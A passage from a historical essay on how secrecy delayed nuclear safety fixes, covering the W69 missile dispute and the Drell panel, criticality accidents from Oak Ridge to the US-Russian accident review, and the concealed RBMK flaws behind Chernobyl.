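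That year the Department of Energy also commissioned a review of its safety management, led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer working for a contractor. His panel used the W69 as its main example and warned that the chance of an accident would stay unacceptably high until the government resolved such concerns. Moe briefed the findings around the weapons complex, with little result. Shortly before leaving office in 1989, Welber signed another warning. Hoping to preserve good relations, he had softened the draft and addressed it to Wade instead of the under secretary, but he received no answer.

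The deadlock eased partly by chance. Senator John Glenn of Ohio was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and on 26 April 1989 the two senators spent half a day at Sandia. After Peurifoy's briefing, Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, had heard about the problem. Watkins had not, and Glenn, who was about to travel with him, promised to bring it up. Moe soon had a contract to brief Watkins and Richard Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Sandia's executive vice president at first refused to approve Peurifoy's travel.

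The missile nevertheless stayed on alert for another year. A new joint safety committee commissioned a special study of the missile, and Barker, the committee's co-chairman, required numerical estimates of the risk. In spring 1990 members of Congress questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the W69. All three expressed concern, Livermore's director most strongly. On 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. According to Stevens's summary, the article also covered the directors' testimony, the unfinished study and the quarrels between the two departments.

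Within about two weeks, Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers until the study was complete. The study concluded in July that the weapon's safety was inadequate, and in December Cheney made the ban permanent.

The National Security Archive credits Glenn's interest, the directors' testimony and especially the *Post*'s reporting with breaking down barriers to information. Stevens calls the idea that the directors brought about the change "nonsensical", because he had heard that the questions caught them unprepared. He had a long history with some of them, including Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974. Even if the directors testified reluctantly, their testimony gave the *Post* material for its story.

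### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, appointed three physicists to review the safety of the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, which also included John Foster, a former director of Livermore who now worked for the defence contractor TRW, and Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley. This was a cleared outside review, in which people with security clearances examine a secret programme without answering to those who run it.

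The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, let the panel decide what it needed for the review, and Watkins promised his department's full cooperation. The panel received formal briefings and visited a Trident submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, but had no chance to see the Army's weapons in the field. All three members had government experience, and Foster had once run a laboratory whose designs were under review. This background made them less independent of the programme, but it also let them judge the technical arguments for themselves.

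In December the committee published most of the report and kept the section on individual weapons classified. This sanitised version preserved the safety lessons without the secret details. A journal reprinted an extract as Drell, Foster and Townes's *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990). Stevens considers the report the first broad account of the safety process that the public could easily obtain.

The panel praised the two departments for having had no accident that dispersed plutonium since 1968, but it was troubled that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade after learning of them. It attributed this to priorities and organisation. The programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and favoured building new ones, so officials kept unsafe weapons in service while they waited for replacements. The group reviewing a weapon's safety was usually made up mostly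 of military officers and civilian employees from the service that used it, which put their careers in conflict with their task. The Department of Energy also had no permanent head of its weapons programmes for more than three years.

New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. Earlier calculations had modeled explosions in only two dimensions, and some of their results were misleading.

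The panel also questioned the W88, a warhead just entering production for the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 officials had chosen conventional explosive for it because insensitive explosive, which is safer, contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept seven warheads per missile instead of eight, about 10% less range, or a modestly lower yield per warhead. The panel asked the government to review the decision but did not say which option was best. Readers without a clearance could now see what the military had gained by using the riskier explosive.

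Its main recommendations were:

- Independent "red teams" should look for flaws in the design and handling of each weapon, and be able to take unresolved disputes to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.
- A permanent advisory committee should report directly to both secretaries, and the laboratory directors should have direct access to them on exceptional safety matters.
- All weapons should have the strong-link system, and those loaded onto aircraft should also have insensitive explosive and fire-resistant plutonium cores.
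- In any dispute, the burden should be on showing that a weapon is safe, because a lack of evidence of danger is not enough.

The W69 dispute had centered on the burden of proof. The Department of Energy's experts said that nobody could calculate how the old hardware would behave in an accident, and they saw this as a reason to withdraw the missile. Barker demanded numbers, which left the critics to measure a risk defined mainly by its unpredictability. The numbers that analysts produced supported the critics.

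Cheney had suspended alert loading before the panel reported, so that decision cannot be credited to the panel. The panel argued that the ban was too narrow because the Air Force could still load the missiles in a crisis, when crews would be under great stress.

### How much of the delay secrecy explains

Officials working under the same secrecy rules handled other flaws quickly. Sandia pressed for a recall of the W72 as soon as it found the problem, and the panel praised the government for promptly modifying some nuclear artillery shells. The W72 was cheap to fix because so few existed. Fixing the aircraft-delivered weapons would have required a large programme, and the Air Force relied on them for its alert force. Cost and readiness therefore explain much of the difference in speed.

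Rivalry between agencies made agreement harder. Some officers resented advice from the Department of Energy, the civilian department that designed the weapons. In the late 1970s, the Army's representative on nuclear safety openly denied that the department had any legitimate role once weapons were in military hands.

Some officials may also have honestly believed that the risk was small. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect". A clean record is weak evidence about rare accidents, but it was the most familiar evidence available. Sceptical officials could also reasonably question the laboratories' motives, because safety problems strengthened the case for new designs and for continued nuclear testing, which some members of Congress wanted to end.

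Secrecy shielded officials from outside pressure. Cheney and Watkins could have acted after Moe's briefing in 1989, but the missile stayed on alert. It came off alert within about two weeks of the public learning of the dispute. This suggests that publicity achieved something that better information inside the government had not. But this is a single case, and the Cold War was ending, which made bomber alert less valuable. The special study would also probably have created pressure for a ban that summer anyway.

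Secrecy probably mattered less for the retrofits, which needed money and years of work. By the end of 1988, without any comparable publicity, the Air Force had finished safety retrofits on the B28 and B53 bombs it kept on bomber alert, although the bombs still fell short of modern standards. Taking the W69 off alert required little more than an order from the Secretary of Defense, which public scrutiny could have brought about years earlier.

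Congress was partly informed, as the closed hearing of 1988 shows. But a legislator who learned about a flaw in a classified briefing could not explain it to voters or ask outside scientists without clearances to check what officials said. Secrecy also made it easier to omit information. In 1989, junior officers working for Barker and Wade strongly resisted when Sandia employees tried to include the W69 in the annual safety report to the President. The President could see anything, so classification did not require leaving the weapon out. The officers could try to do so because so few people outside the two departments would have noticed.

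The reviews of 1985 and 1988 had already reached many of the Drell panel's conclusions, and their members also had access to secret information. The 1985 review answered to the President and the 1988 review to the Department of Energy. The Drell panel answered to Congress, which controlled the budget, and published most of its reasoning. Access alone is therefore not enough to make an outside review effective, whether of weapons or of AI companies. Reviewers also need an audience that can act on their findings and has no stake in the original decision.

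Even then, attention can fade. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged in the mid-1990s that retirements and other changes had resolved most of the panel's concerns. The end of the Cold War had made many of those retirements easier. Over the same period, Stevens saw senior officials stop attending the joint safety committee created in 1989 and send lower-ranking staff instead. In mid-1994 the government merged the committee into another one, although an original member objected that this would cripple its safety work.

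## Criticality accidents from wartime Oak Ridge to a shared record

The W69 dispute concerned finished weapons, but the people who processed uranium and plutonium for such weapons faced another danger, the criticality accident, in which a nuclear chain reaction starts by mistake. During the Second World War, the Army kept the physics of these accidents secret from workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee. By 2000, American and Russian specialists had jointly published accounts of 60 criticality accidents, many at formerly secret Soviet sites.

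### How a chain reaction starts in a plant

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. N₀ initial fissions lead to N₀ × kⁿ fissions after n generations, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1, continues at a constant rate if k is exactly 1 (the material is then "critical"), and grows if k is above 1.

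Adding material raises k because a smaller share of the neutrons reach the surface and escape. A compact shape has the same effect. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Water around a vessel, or a person standing next to it, can also reflect escaping neutrons back inside. Once the reaction starts, heat and gas bubbles expand the liquid and usually push k below 1 again, though the reaction may restart when the liquid settles. Such an accident can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation without wrecking the plant. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists nine deaths but no damaged equipment in 22 accidents at processing plants.

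An accident at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant in June 1958 involved all of these factors. The plant stored uranium solution in tubes 127 mm wide, too narrow for the intended solutions to become critical. During a shutdown, solution leaked through a valve into one of the tubes. Operators thought the tubes held only water from a leak test and drained them into a 55-gallon drum. The uranium solution came out first. A chain reaction began when the drum held about 56 litres, in a pool 55 cm across and 23 cm deep. The operator beside the drum saw yellow-brown fumes and stepped away seconds before a blue flash. Water kept flowing in, which strengthened the reaction for about 11 minutes and then diluted the uranium enough to stop it. Eight people received significant doses of radiation.

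The liquid in the drum had a surface area of about 0.9 square metres. The same volume would have filled 4.4 metres of 127 mm tube, with a surface area of about 1.8 square metres, so neutrons would have had twice the area to escape through.

### Segrè and Feynman at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. As Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below*, the staff at Oak Ridge could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even with written instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place.

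When Segrè arrived, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know even that much. Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms by Feynman's recollection, and assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. The officials blamed Segrè's visit for upsetting the staff.

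Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would accumulate. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium, one for solutions and the other, led by Richard Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found hazards that Segrè had missed. For example, Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

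Oppenheimer had named several technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the briefing and understand it. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They attended, but a colonel wanted Feynman to give them only the safety rules, without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they got a full explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

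The immediate remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to solutions and to keep boxes of uranium farther apart. Oak Ridge also set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers redesigned the planned plant so that a single stuck valve would not let uranium accumulate. A few months later, they showed Feynman the blueprints. He did not recognise one of the symbols, so he pointed to it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The symbol did represent a valve, and the engineers found a problem they had missed.

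### How well the story holds up

Feynman told this story decades later, as entertainment, and the evidence for the exchange with the colonel is his own account. Other sources support the background. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge in 1943, remembered that staff could refer to uranium only by a codename, under threat of imprisonment.

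Secrecy was only part of the problem, because much of the information did not yet exist. In a history reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), the Los Alamos physicist Hugh Paxton explains that engineers had to design the wartime plants without criticality guidance. The experiments needed enriched uranium and plutonium, which the plants had not yet produced. A team from Oak Ridge went to Los Alamos for some of the earliest such experiments in early 1946, months after Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant had begun operating. The Army did withhold the principle, elementary at Los Alamos, that water makes a small amount of uranium dangerous.

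Feynman overstates some details. He says that a reaction needs only a hundredth as much uranium when the uranium is in water. McLaughlin and colleagues' reconstructions of two later accidents with dilute uranium solutions, at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, imply a critical mass of 1.2 to 1.5 kilograms for a sphere, or about a fifteenth of 20 kilograms. He also says that the plant would have blown up if nobody had acted, but the later accidents suggest that a criticality accident would have irradiated the workers and left the building standing. The first recorded criticality accident in an American processing plant came in 1958, so the visits may have helped, though the plants also handled much less material in the early years.

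Los Alamos had criticality accidents of its own, even though its scientists understood the physics. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reviews four that happened there in 1945 and 1946. In August 1945, a researcher working alone received a fatal dose of radiation while stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere. The laboratory then banned solo work on hazardous experiments but still allowed people to assemble them by hand. The following May, Louis Slotin, a physicist who had advised on the Oak Ridge experiments, also received a fatal dose while demonstrating a similar experiment at a colleague's request, with no written plan. After his accident, the laboratory suspended all hand assembly until it had built a remotely controlled facility. Malenfant blames managers for failing to require proper procedures, safety controls and records.

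### From LA-3611 to LA-13638

Los Alamos circulated accounts of its accidents to discourage repetition. William Stratton, who worked in its critical experiments group, collected the available descriptions in report LA-3611, published in 1967. A colleague, David Smith, revised it as *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton and Smith, 1989). These reports were valuable partly because they were detailed. By contrast, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a table of American accidents, attributes a 1967 accident at Los Alamos simply to improper procedures, which gives engineers elsewhere very little to learn from.

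In the early 1990s, American and Russian laboratories began exchanging information on several kinds of nuclear safety. The work on criticality led to the 2000 edition, LA-13638, whose three American and three Russian authors worked from original Russian notes and interviews with people who knew the accidents first-hand. Gennadiy Starodubtsev, from the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals, spent two long evenings in Los Alamos answering questions about Mayak's seven accidents.

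| Location | Processing plants | Experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 13 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 |
| Canada, France, Belgium, Yugoslavia and Argentina | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 38 |

In the processing plants, 21 of the 22 accidents involved solutions or slurries, and one involved plutonium metal. None happened in storage or transport.

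All 19 Russian accidents were new to the 2000 edition. Two happened in 1997, and Cold War secrecy had hidden the other 17. Twelve of those 17 were in processing plants: seven at Mayak between 1953 and 1968, four at the Siberian Chemical Combine in the closed city of Tomsk-7 between 1961 and 1978, and one at Electrostal, near Moscow, in 1965. The remaining five were experimental accidents at the weapons laboratories Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 and at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute. McLaughlin and colleagues described these cases at greater length because readers had almost nowhere else to read about them.

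The first Mayak accident, in March 1953, happened in conditions like those Segrè found at Oak Ridge. Two operators moved plutonium solution into a vessel without knowing that it already held five litres. The liquid foamed and grew hot. Neither man had any training in criticality safety, so they did not recognise what had happened, told nobody and finished their shift. An investigation began only when one of them, who eventually lost both legs, fell seriously ill two days later.

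### Would earlier sharing have helped?

Wide vessels were a recurring cause. Before the 1953 accident, Soviet plants used them almost everywhere because they increased production.

| Accident | Width of vessel | What the plant then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, April 1957 | 45 cm | Cleaned and reinstalled nearly the same equipment |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | 100 cm | Installed narrow pipes before restarting, after about six weeks |
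| Mayak, December 1960 | 35 cm | Replaced that vessel with one of a safe shape |
| Mayak, September 1962 | 45 cm | Resumed work after a short clean-up |
| Tomsk-7, January and December 1963 | 39 and 50 cm | Replaced nearly all wide vessels by September 1964 |
| Mayak, December 1965 | 45 cm | Replaced about 94% of process equipment over two to three years |

The best case for earlier sharing comes from Mayak in January 1958. After an accident killed an operator there in April 1957, the staff wanted to know how much solution the plant's vessels could safely hold. The Soviet Union had no directly applicable measurements, so they set up their own experiment in the plant. On 2 January, the experimenters decided to skip the slow process of draining the solution into small bottles, and three of them lifted the 75 cm tank to pour out the rest by hand. The solution went critical because it changed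 shape and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. All three died within six days. The experimenters had departed from their own procedure, but the experiment might have been unnecessary if American laboratories, which had been experimenting with such solutions since at least 1949, had shared their results.

Information from Mayak might also have helped Los Alamos. When a safety committee there reviewed the plutonium plant in late 1958, the laboratory already planned to replace the plant's wide tanks with narrow pipes. It judged that its existing rules, which had worked for more than seven years, would be good enough for the six to eight months this would take. About a month after the review, a worker switched on a stirrer in one of the tanks and received a fatal dose. By then, three accidents in wide vessels at Mayak had killed four people. News of those deaths might have persuaded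 Los Alamos to hurry. But the wide tanks had stayed in use even after the accident at Y-12 in June 1958, which was a warning from within the American programme.

Soviet managers had their own accidents to learn from but were still slow to make changes. Mayak's managers understood the value of a safer vessel shape by 1960, when they replaced a single vessel, but they took until about 1968 to replace nearly all of them. The delay was more likely due to high production targets than to ignorance.

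The argument for sharing accident reports is stronger when the hazard is less obvious. Organic solvent sitting on top of a weak plutonium or uranium solution can extract metal from each new batch until the solvent becomes dangerously concentrated. This happened in a vessel at Tomsk-7 in December 1963, where the level sensors could not detect the solvent because it conducted electricity poorly. An accident at the British plant at Windscale in August 1970 happened in much the same way. Solvent had collected in a vessel for months, perhaps as long as two years, until about 39 litres of it held about 2.15 kilograms of plutonium. An engineer who had read about the Tomsk-7 accident might have checked for trapped solvent. However, Windscale's staff could already have read about the 1958 Los Alamos accident, which also involved a solvent layer rich in plutonium.

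These are judgements about individual cases because there were too few accidents for statistical analysis, as the safety specialist Roy Reider pointed out in a 1973 lecture that Schlesser reprints. Every processing accident also had several causes. The rate in both countries fell from about one a year around 1960 to about one a decade after the mid-1960s, even though the Soviet record stayed closed. The dates are consistent with each country learning mainly from its own accidents, but also with Soviet engineers learning from American publications.

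### Why this record could be opened

An engineer can learn the safety lesson from the size of a vessel, the concentration of a solution and the position of a valve. These details reveal little about how to build a bomb, which also depends on shaping and compressing the metal. They also do not help an enemy disable a weapon, as a description of its safety switches might. Civilian fuel plants face the same hazard, so the lessons are useful well beyond the weapons programmes. The experiments with metal spheres are more closely related to weapon design, but their descriptions still mostly cover how people and machines brought the parts too close together.

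The same facts were more sensitive when they were new. The account of the 1953 accident lists the plutonium in each of seven vessels at Mayak that day, about 1.9 kilograms in all according to the plant's log. American analysts trying to estimate Soviet production would have valued that figure in 1953. By 2000 it was mainly of historical interest. In 1953, a report that left out the plant's name and the quantities could have warned other plants about wide vessels and untrained operators while still protecting most of the secret.

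The 2000 edition circulated widely, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* (2000) listed it within weeks. American practice had moved far from the colonel's order at Oak Ridge. A guide from Idaho National Laboratory (2006) states that people who handle such material must understand the basics of criticality.

Open publication could not ensure that every company learned from earlier accidents. In September 1999, when the new edition was almost ready for the printer, three workers at a commercial fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, were preparing uranium solution for a research reactor. The approved procedure called for narrow storage columns, but these were awkward to drain, so the workers poured the solution into a tank 45 cm wide. Two of them died. The plant's licence described a criticality accident as not credible,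 and McLaughlin and colleagues found that people at every level of the company understood the danger poorly. They delayed printing to add the accident to the record.

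## Reactor flaws kept from operators before Chernobyl

The secrecy that hid Mayak's criticality accidents also covered Soviet civilian power stations. On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. The reactor was an RBMK, a type the Soviet Union used at five stations. Its designers had known for more than two years that its shutdown rods could briefly speed up the chain reaction. Another RBMK, near Leningrad, had suffered a serious accident in 1975.

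The fullest account of these warnings is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The report, usually known as INSAG-7, includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

### A reactor from the weapons ministry

The RBMK came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Its layout followed that of earlier reactors that made plutonium for bombs. NIKIET, which designed the reactor, and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which supervised the science, both worked under this ministry. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry was arrogant because it had its own closed cities and "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition".

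In 1966 the Soviet government planned 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, including 8 from RBMKs. Chernobyl's planners compared the RBMK with two other reactors and rated it the worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries chose it in 1969 anyway, because its equipment was easier to obtain. Steinberg says that Soviet industry could not mass-produce the steel vessels for the main alternative, and that the government wanted nuclear power quickly to export more oil and gas.

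Chernobyl's operators answered to the Ministry of Power, which ran the plant, while the reactor's designers answered to a different ministry. According to Steinberg's commission, the state committee supervising nuclear safety was part of the designers' ministry until 1984.

### The two flaws

In Oak Ridge's uranium solutions, water made a chain reaction more likely because it slowed the neutrons. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbs them. When some of the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction speeds up.

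Engineers call the steam bubbles voids. The void coefficient measures how much reactivity changes when the proportion of steam changes. Reactivity is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of further fissions each fission causes, so it is positive when the reaction is growing. With a positive void coefficient, extra steam raises the power, which makes more steam.

In an RBMK with well-used fuel, about 0.5% of neutrons emerge after a short delay, which normally gives people and machinery time to respond. Engineers call this share β. If reactivity rises above β, the reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. According to the IAEA report, each additional 1% of steam added up to 0.00025 to the reactivity of such a core. Losing all the water would therefore add

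100 × 0.00025 = 0.025, or about 5β.

The designers' accident analysis had assumed a rise to only 2β, followed by a fall that would shut the reactor down.

The second flaw was in the control rods. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons, and a 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below it to keep water out of the channel when operators raised the absorber. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up.

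Both flaws became more dangerous as operators withdrew control rods. The operating reactivity margin measured roughly how many rods' worth of absorption remained in the core. At Chernobyl, operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods.

### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975, the crew of Leningrad's Unit 1 was taking a turbine out of service for repairs. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) describes how an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, which triggered an emergency shutdown. During the restart, a local power surge destroyed a fuel channel, and the plant released radioactive material. The crew had run the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods. About three-quarters of the station's staff were experienced professionals, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

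A commission set up by the weapons ministry in 1976 understood that the reactor's design had contributed to the Leningrad accident. It discussed a faster emergency shutdown system to counter the effect of steam and asked for more calculations, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. Steinberg's commission found that nobody told the people in charge of operating other RBMKs the real causes. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer, was training at Leningrad at the time but did not see the accident. Some information may therefore have reached Chernobyl informally, but the IAEA group concluded that the plant's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the accident.

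From 1976 the designers introduced more highly enriched fuel and automatic controls for local power levels, but as the new fuel burned, the void effect again approached 5β. They did not install a faster shutdown system. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also drive in short rods from below, which would have absorbed neutrons where the graphite caused trouble. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never received this change.

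### Ignalina, 1983

In late 1983, physicists testing the control rods of a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, saw reactivity rise as the rods began to descend. Tests at Chernobyl's Unit 4 showed a slightly smaller effect.

On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned that triggering the emergency system after power had been reduced might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It wanted new rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

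The letter that NIKIET sent to the power stations on 2 February 1984 was much calmer. According to a volunteer translation on Forgotten Chernobyl, Y. M. Cherkashov, the institute's deputy head, called the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. He wrote that it had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because rods already partway into the core outweighed the effect. The letter identified the institutes and ministries only by post-box numbers, a normal Soviet secrecy practice, but its mailing list named the directors of Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl.

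Cherkashov reported an increase of at most 0.01β for a single manual rod, and 0.03β for 24 emergency rods moving together. He proposed allowing up to 150 fully withdrawn rods. Scaling his figures to 150 rods gives a total increase of about 0.2β to 1.5β. The calculation is crude because the effects of separate rods do not simply add, but it shows that the measurements could not rule out a dangerous surge.

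The stations never received the promised restriction on withdrawing rods, and nobody changed the operating instructions. The proposed limit was too weak anyway, since Steinberg's commission calculated that it could have allowed a margin of three to five rods, well below the existing minimum. Chernobyl's director had received a description of the flaw, but the operators had no explanation of what it meant for an emergency shutdown.

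### The night of 26 April 1986

The crew of Unit 4 was testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps if the station lost outside electricity. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without passing this test. The plan called for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts, but shortly after midnight the power dropped to about 30 megawatts, for reasons investigators could not fully establish.

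Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators withdrew more control rods to compensate, but could raise the power to only 200 megawatts. They decided to run the test anyway. At such low power, they had no working instruments to show how the reaction was distributed inside the core.

Later calculations put the margin at eight rods just before the test. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They thought the minimum existed to help them spread power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown system also depended on it.

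The test began at 01:23:04. Steinberg's commission found nothing in the next half minute that required the crew to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. At the control rods' normal speed of 0.4 metres per second, their graphite sections would have taken about three seconds to push out the 1.25 metres of water below them. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power, and fuel channels began to rupture within another six seconds.

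In 1991 the commission could not establish why the operator had pressed the shutdown button. Steinberg later said that the test was over and the shift supervisor had ordered a shutdown. The IAEA group was less certain about the cause of the surge, but thought that steam had probably contributed as the pumps slowed and that the rods were probably decisive. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International disputed the group's account of how the cooling water behaved, but the findings about the void coefficient and the rod defect do not depend on that point.

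The crew most needed to know about the rod flaw nearly an hour before the explosion, when they were deciding whether to withdraw more rods. The commission believed that by about 00:30 the emergency system could probably no longer stop the reactor without damaging the core.

### Blaming the operators

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told experts in Vienna that the accident resulted from "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the crew. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found this plausible and featured it prominently in the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Six years later, in INSAG-7, the group revised much of the case against the crew.

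| Criticism in 1986 | Later finding |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule prohibited this before the accident |
| The crew disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Operating procedures required this at low power |
| The crew ran all eight main pumps | No rule prohibited this, although some pumps exceeded their flow limits |
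| The crew let the margin fall too low | True, but the crew did not know how dangerous this was |

The delegation did not mention the rod flaw, even though Soviet experts had identified it quickly. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led safety research on RBMKs at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to his director blaming the accident on the rods and the void coefficient. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect fitted. Western analysts later proposed the same explanation publicly because they could not reproduce the surge with steam alone. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect abroad in 1987.

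Steinberg says the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, had received a fairly objective account in mid-1986, including the designers' errors. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* describes Politburo members trying to avoid responsibility and find scapegoats. Steinberg does not know why the delegation in Vienna gave a different account, but suspects the weapons ministry wanted to protect the industry's reputation.

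A Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to ten years in prison. Managers at NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute later refused to give Steinberg's commission the reactor data and operating logs it requested. The commission found the evidence in the criminal case files, which were radioactive and kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court. Even so, specialists from the weapons ministry produced most of the studies the commission relied on.

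INSAG-7 still condemned the crew's decision to change the test on the spot while the reactor was in an abnormal state. But the first account was hard to displace. Long after the Soviet Union collapsed, a European Nuclear Society fact sheet still began its explanation with the crew switching off safety systems.

### How much secrecy explains

Secrecy best explains why the operators knew so little. The false explanation for the Leningrad accident left out the information that other plants most needed. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post quoting a book, counts at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl and describes how officials hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators.

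Secrecy does less to explain why the designers did not fix the reactor, since they had the test results and several possible remedies. They had put steady electricity production ahead of rapid shutdown, and nobody outside the ministry could easily overrule them. According to Yusov and colleagues, plant managers also put production targets before safety rules. Poor computing contributed too, because suitable three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident. The designers therefore knew the flaws existed but had not worked out how severe the consequences could be.

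Access to secret information also did not guarantee that people would notice the right danger. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, the KGB officer Samoilov (1983) ranked Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous Soviet stations. He worried that their reactors lacked a protective shell, but did not mention the void coefficient or the control rods.

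After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American investigators published lessons about operator training and the study of operating experience. The Soviet Union did not act on them, according to the IAEA director general's foreword to INSAG-7. Publishing the truth about Leningrad would therefore not have guaranteed a repair.

A frank explanation would still have been valuable. New rods took time and money, but the designers could have told every operator immediately that pressing the shutdown button at a low margin might be dangerous. A stricter rule alone might not have helped, because the crew had already broken the existing rule on the minimum margin. As Feynman had argued at Oak Ridge, people need to understand the reason for a safety rule. Plant managers who understood the flaw could also have urged the designers to fix it.

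### Repairs and the World Association of Nuclear Operators

Within about six weeks of the accident, officials had announced the main technical remedies, many of which engineers had proposed years before. Soviet authorities told the IAEA group that they had made the following changes:

- Engineers added fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel to reduce the void effect.
- They replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds.
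- They installed 24 additional fast-acting rods, which could counter a complete loss of water in less than 2.5 seconds.
- They raised the normal operating margin to between 43 and 48 rods and displayed it in the control room.
- They prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts.

Steinberg also remains worried about several fuel channels rupturing at once. Designers say a modernised RBMK can withstand nine simultaneous ruptures, but he says nobody has tested this experimentally.

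These changes gave plants no way to warn one another. In May 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members send experienced staff to review one another's plants. The reviewers watch people at work, compare what they see with shared standards, and report privately to the plant's managers. Members also report their own incidents to the association, which shares the lessons with other operators.

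Like the US military's safety privilege, this confidentiality encourages candour. But it also prevents the public from checking whether a plant has corrected a problem. Governments still need independent regulators, because the association cannot order a plant to shut down. The exchange also depends on operators being free to report. Such an exchange might have let Leningrad's staff report directly to Chernobyl's in 1975, but only if the weapons ministry had allowed it.

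### One design, many operators

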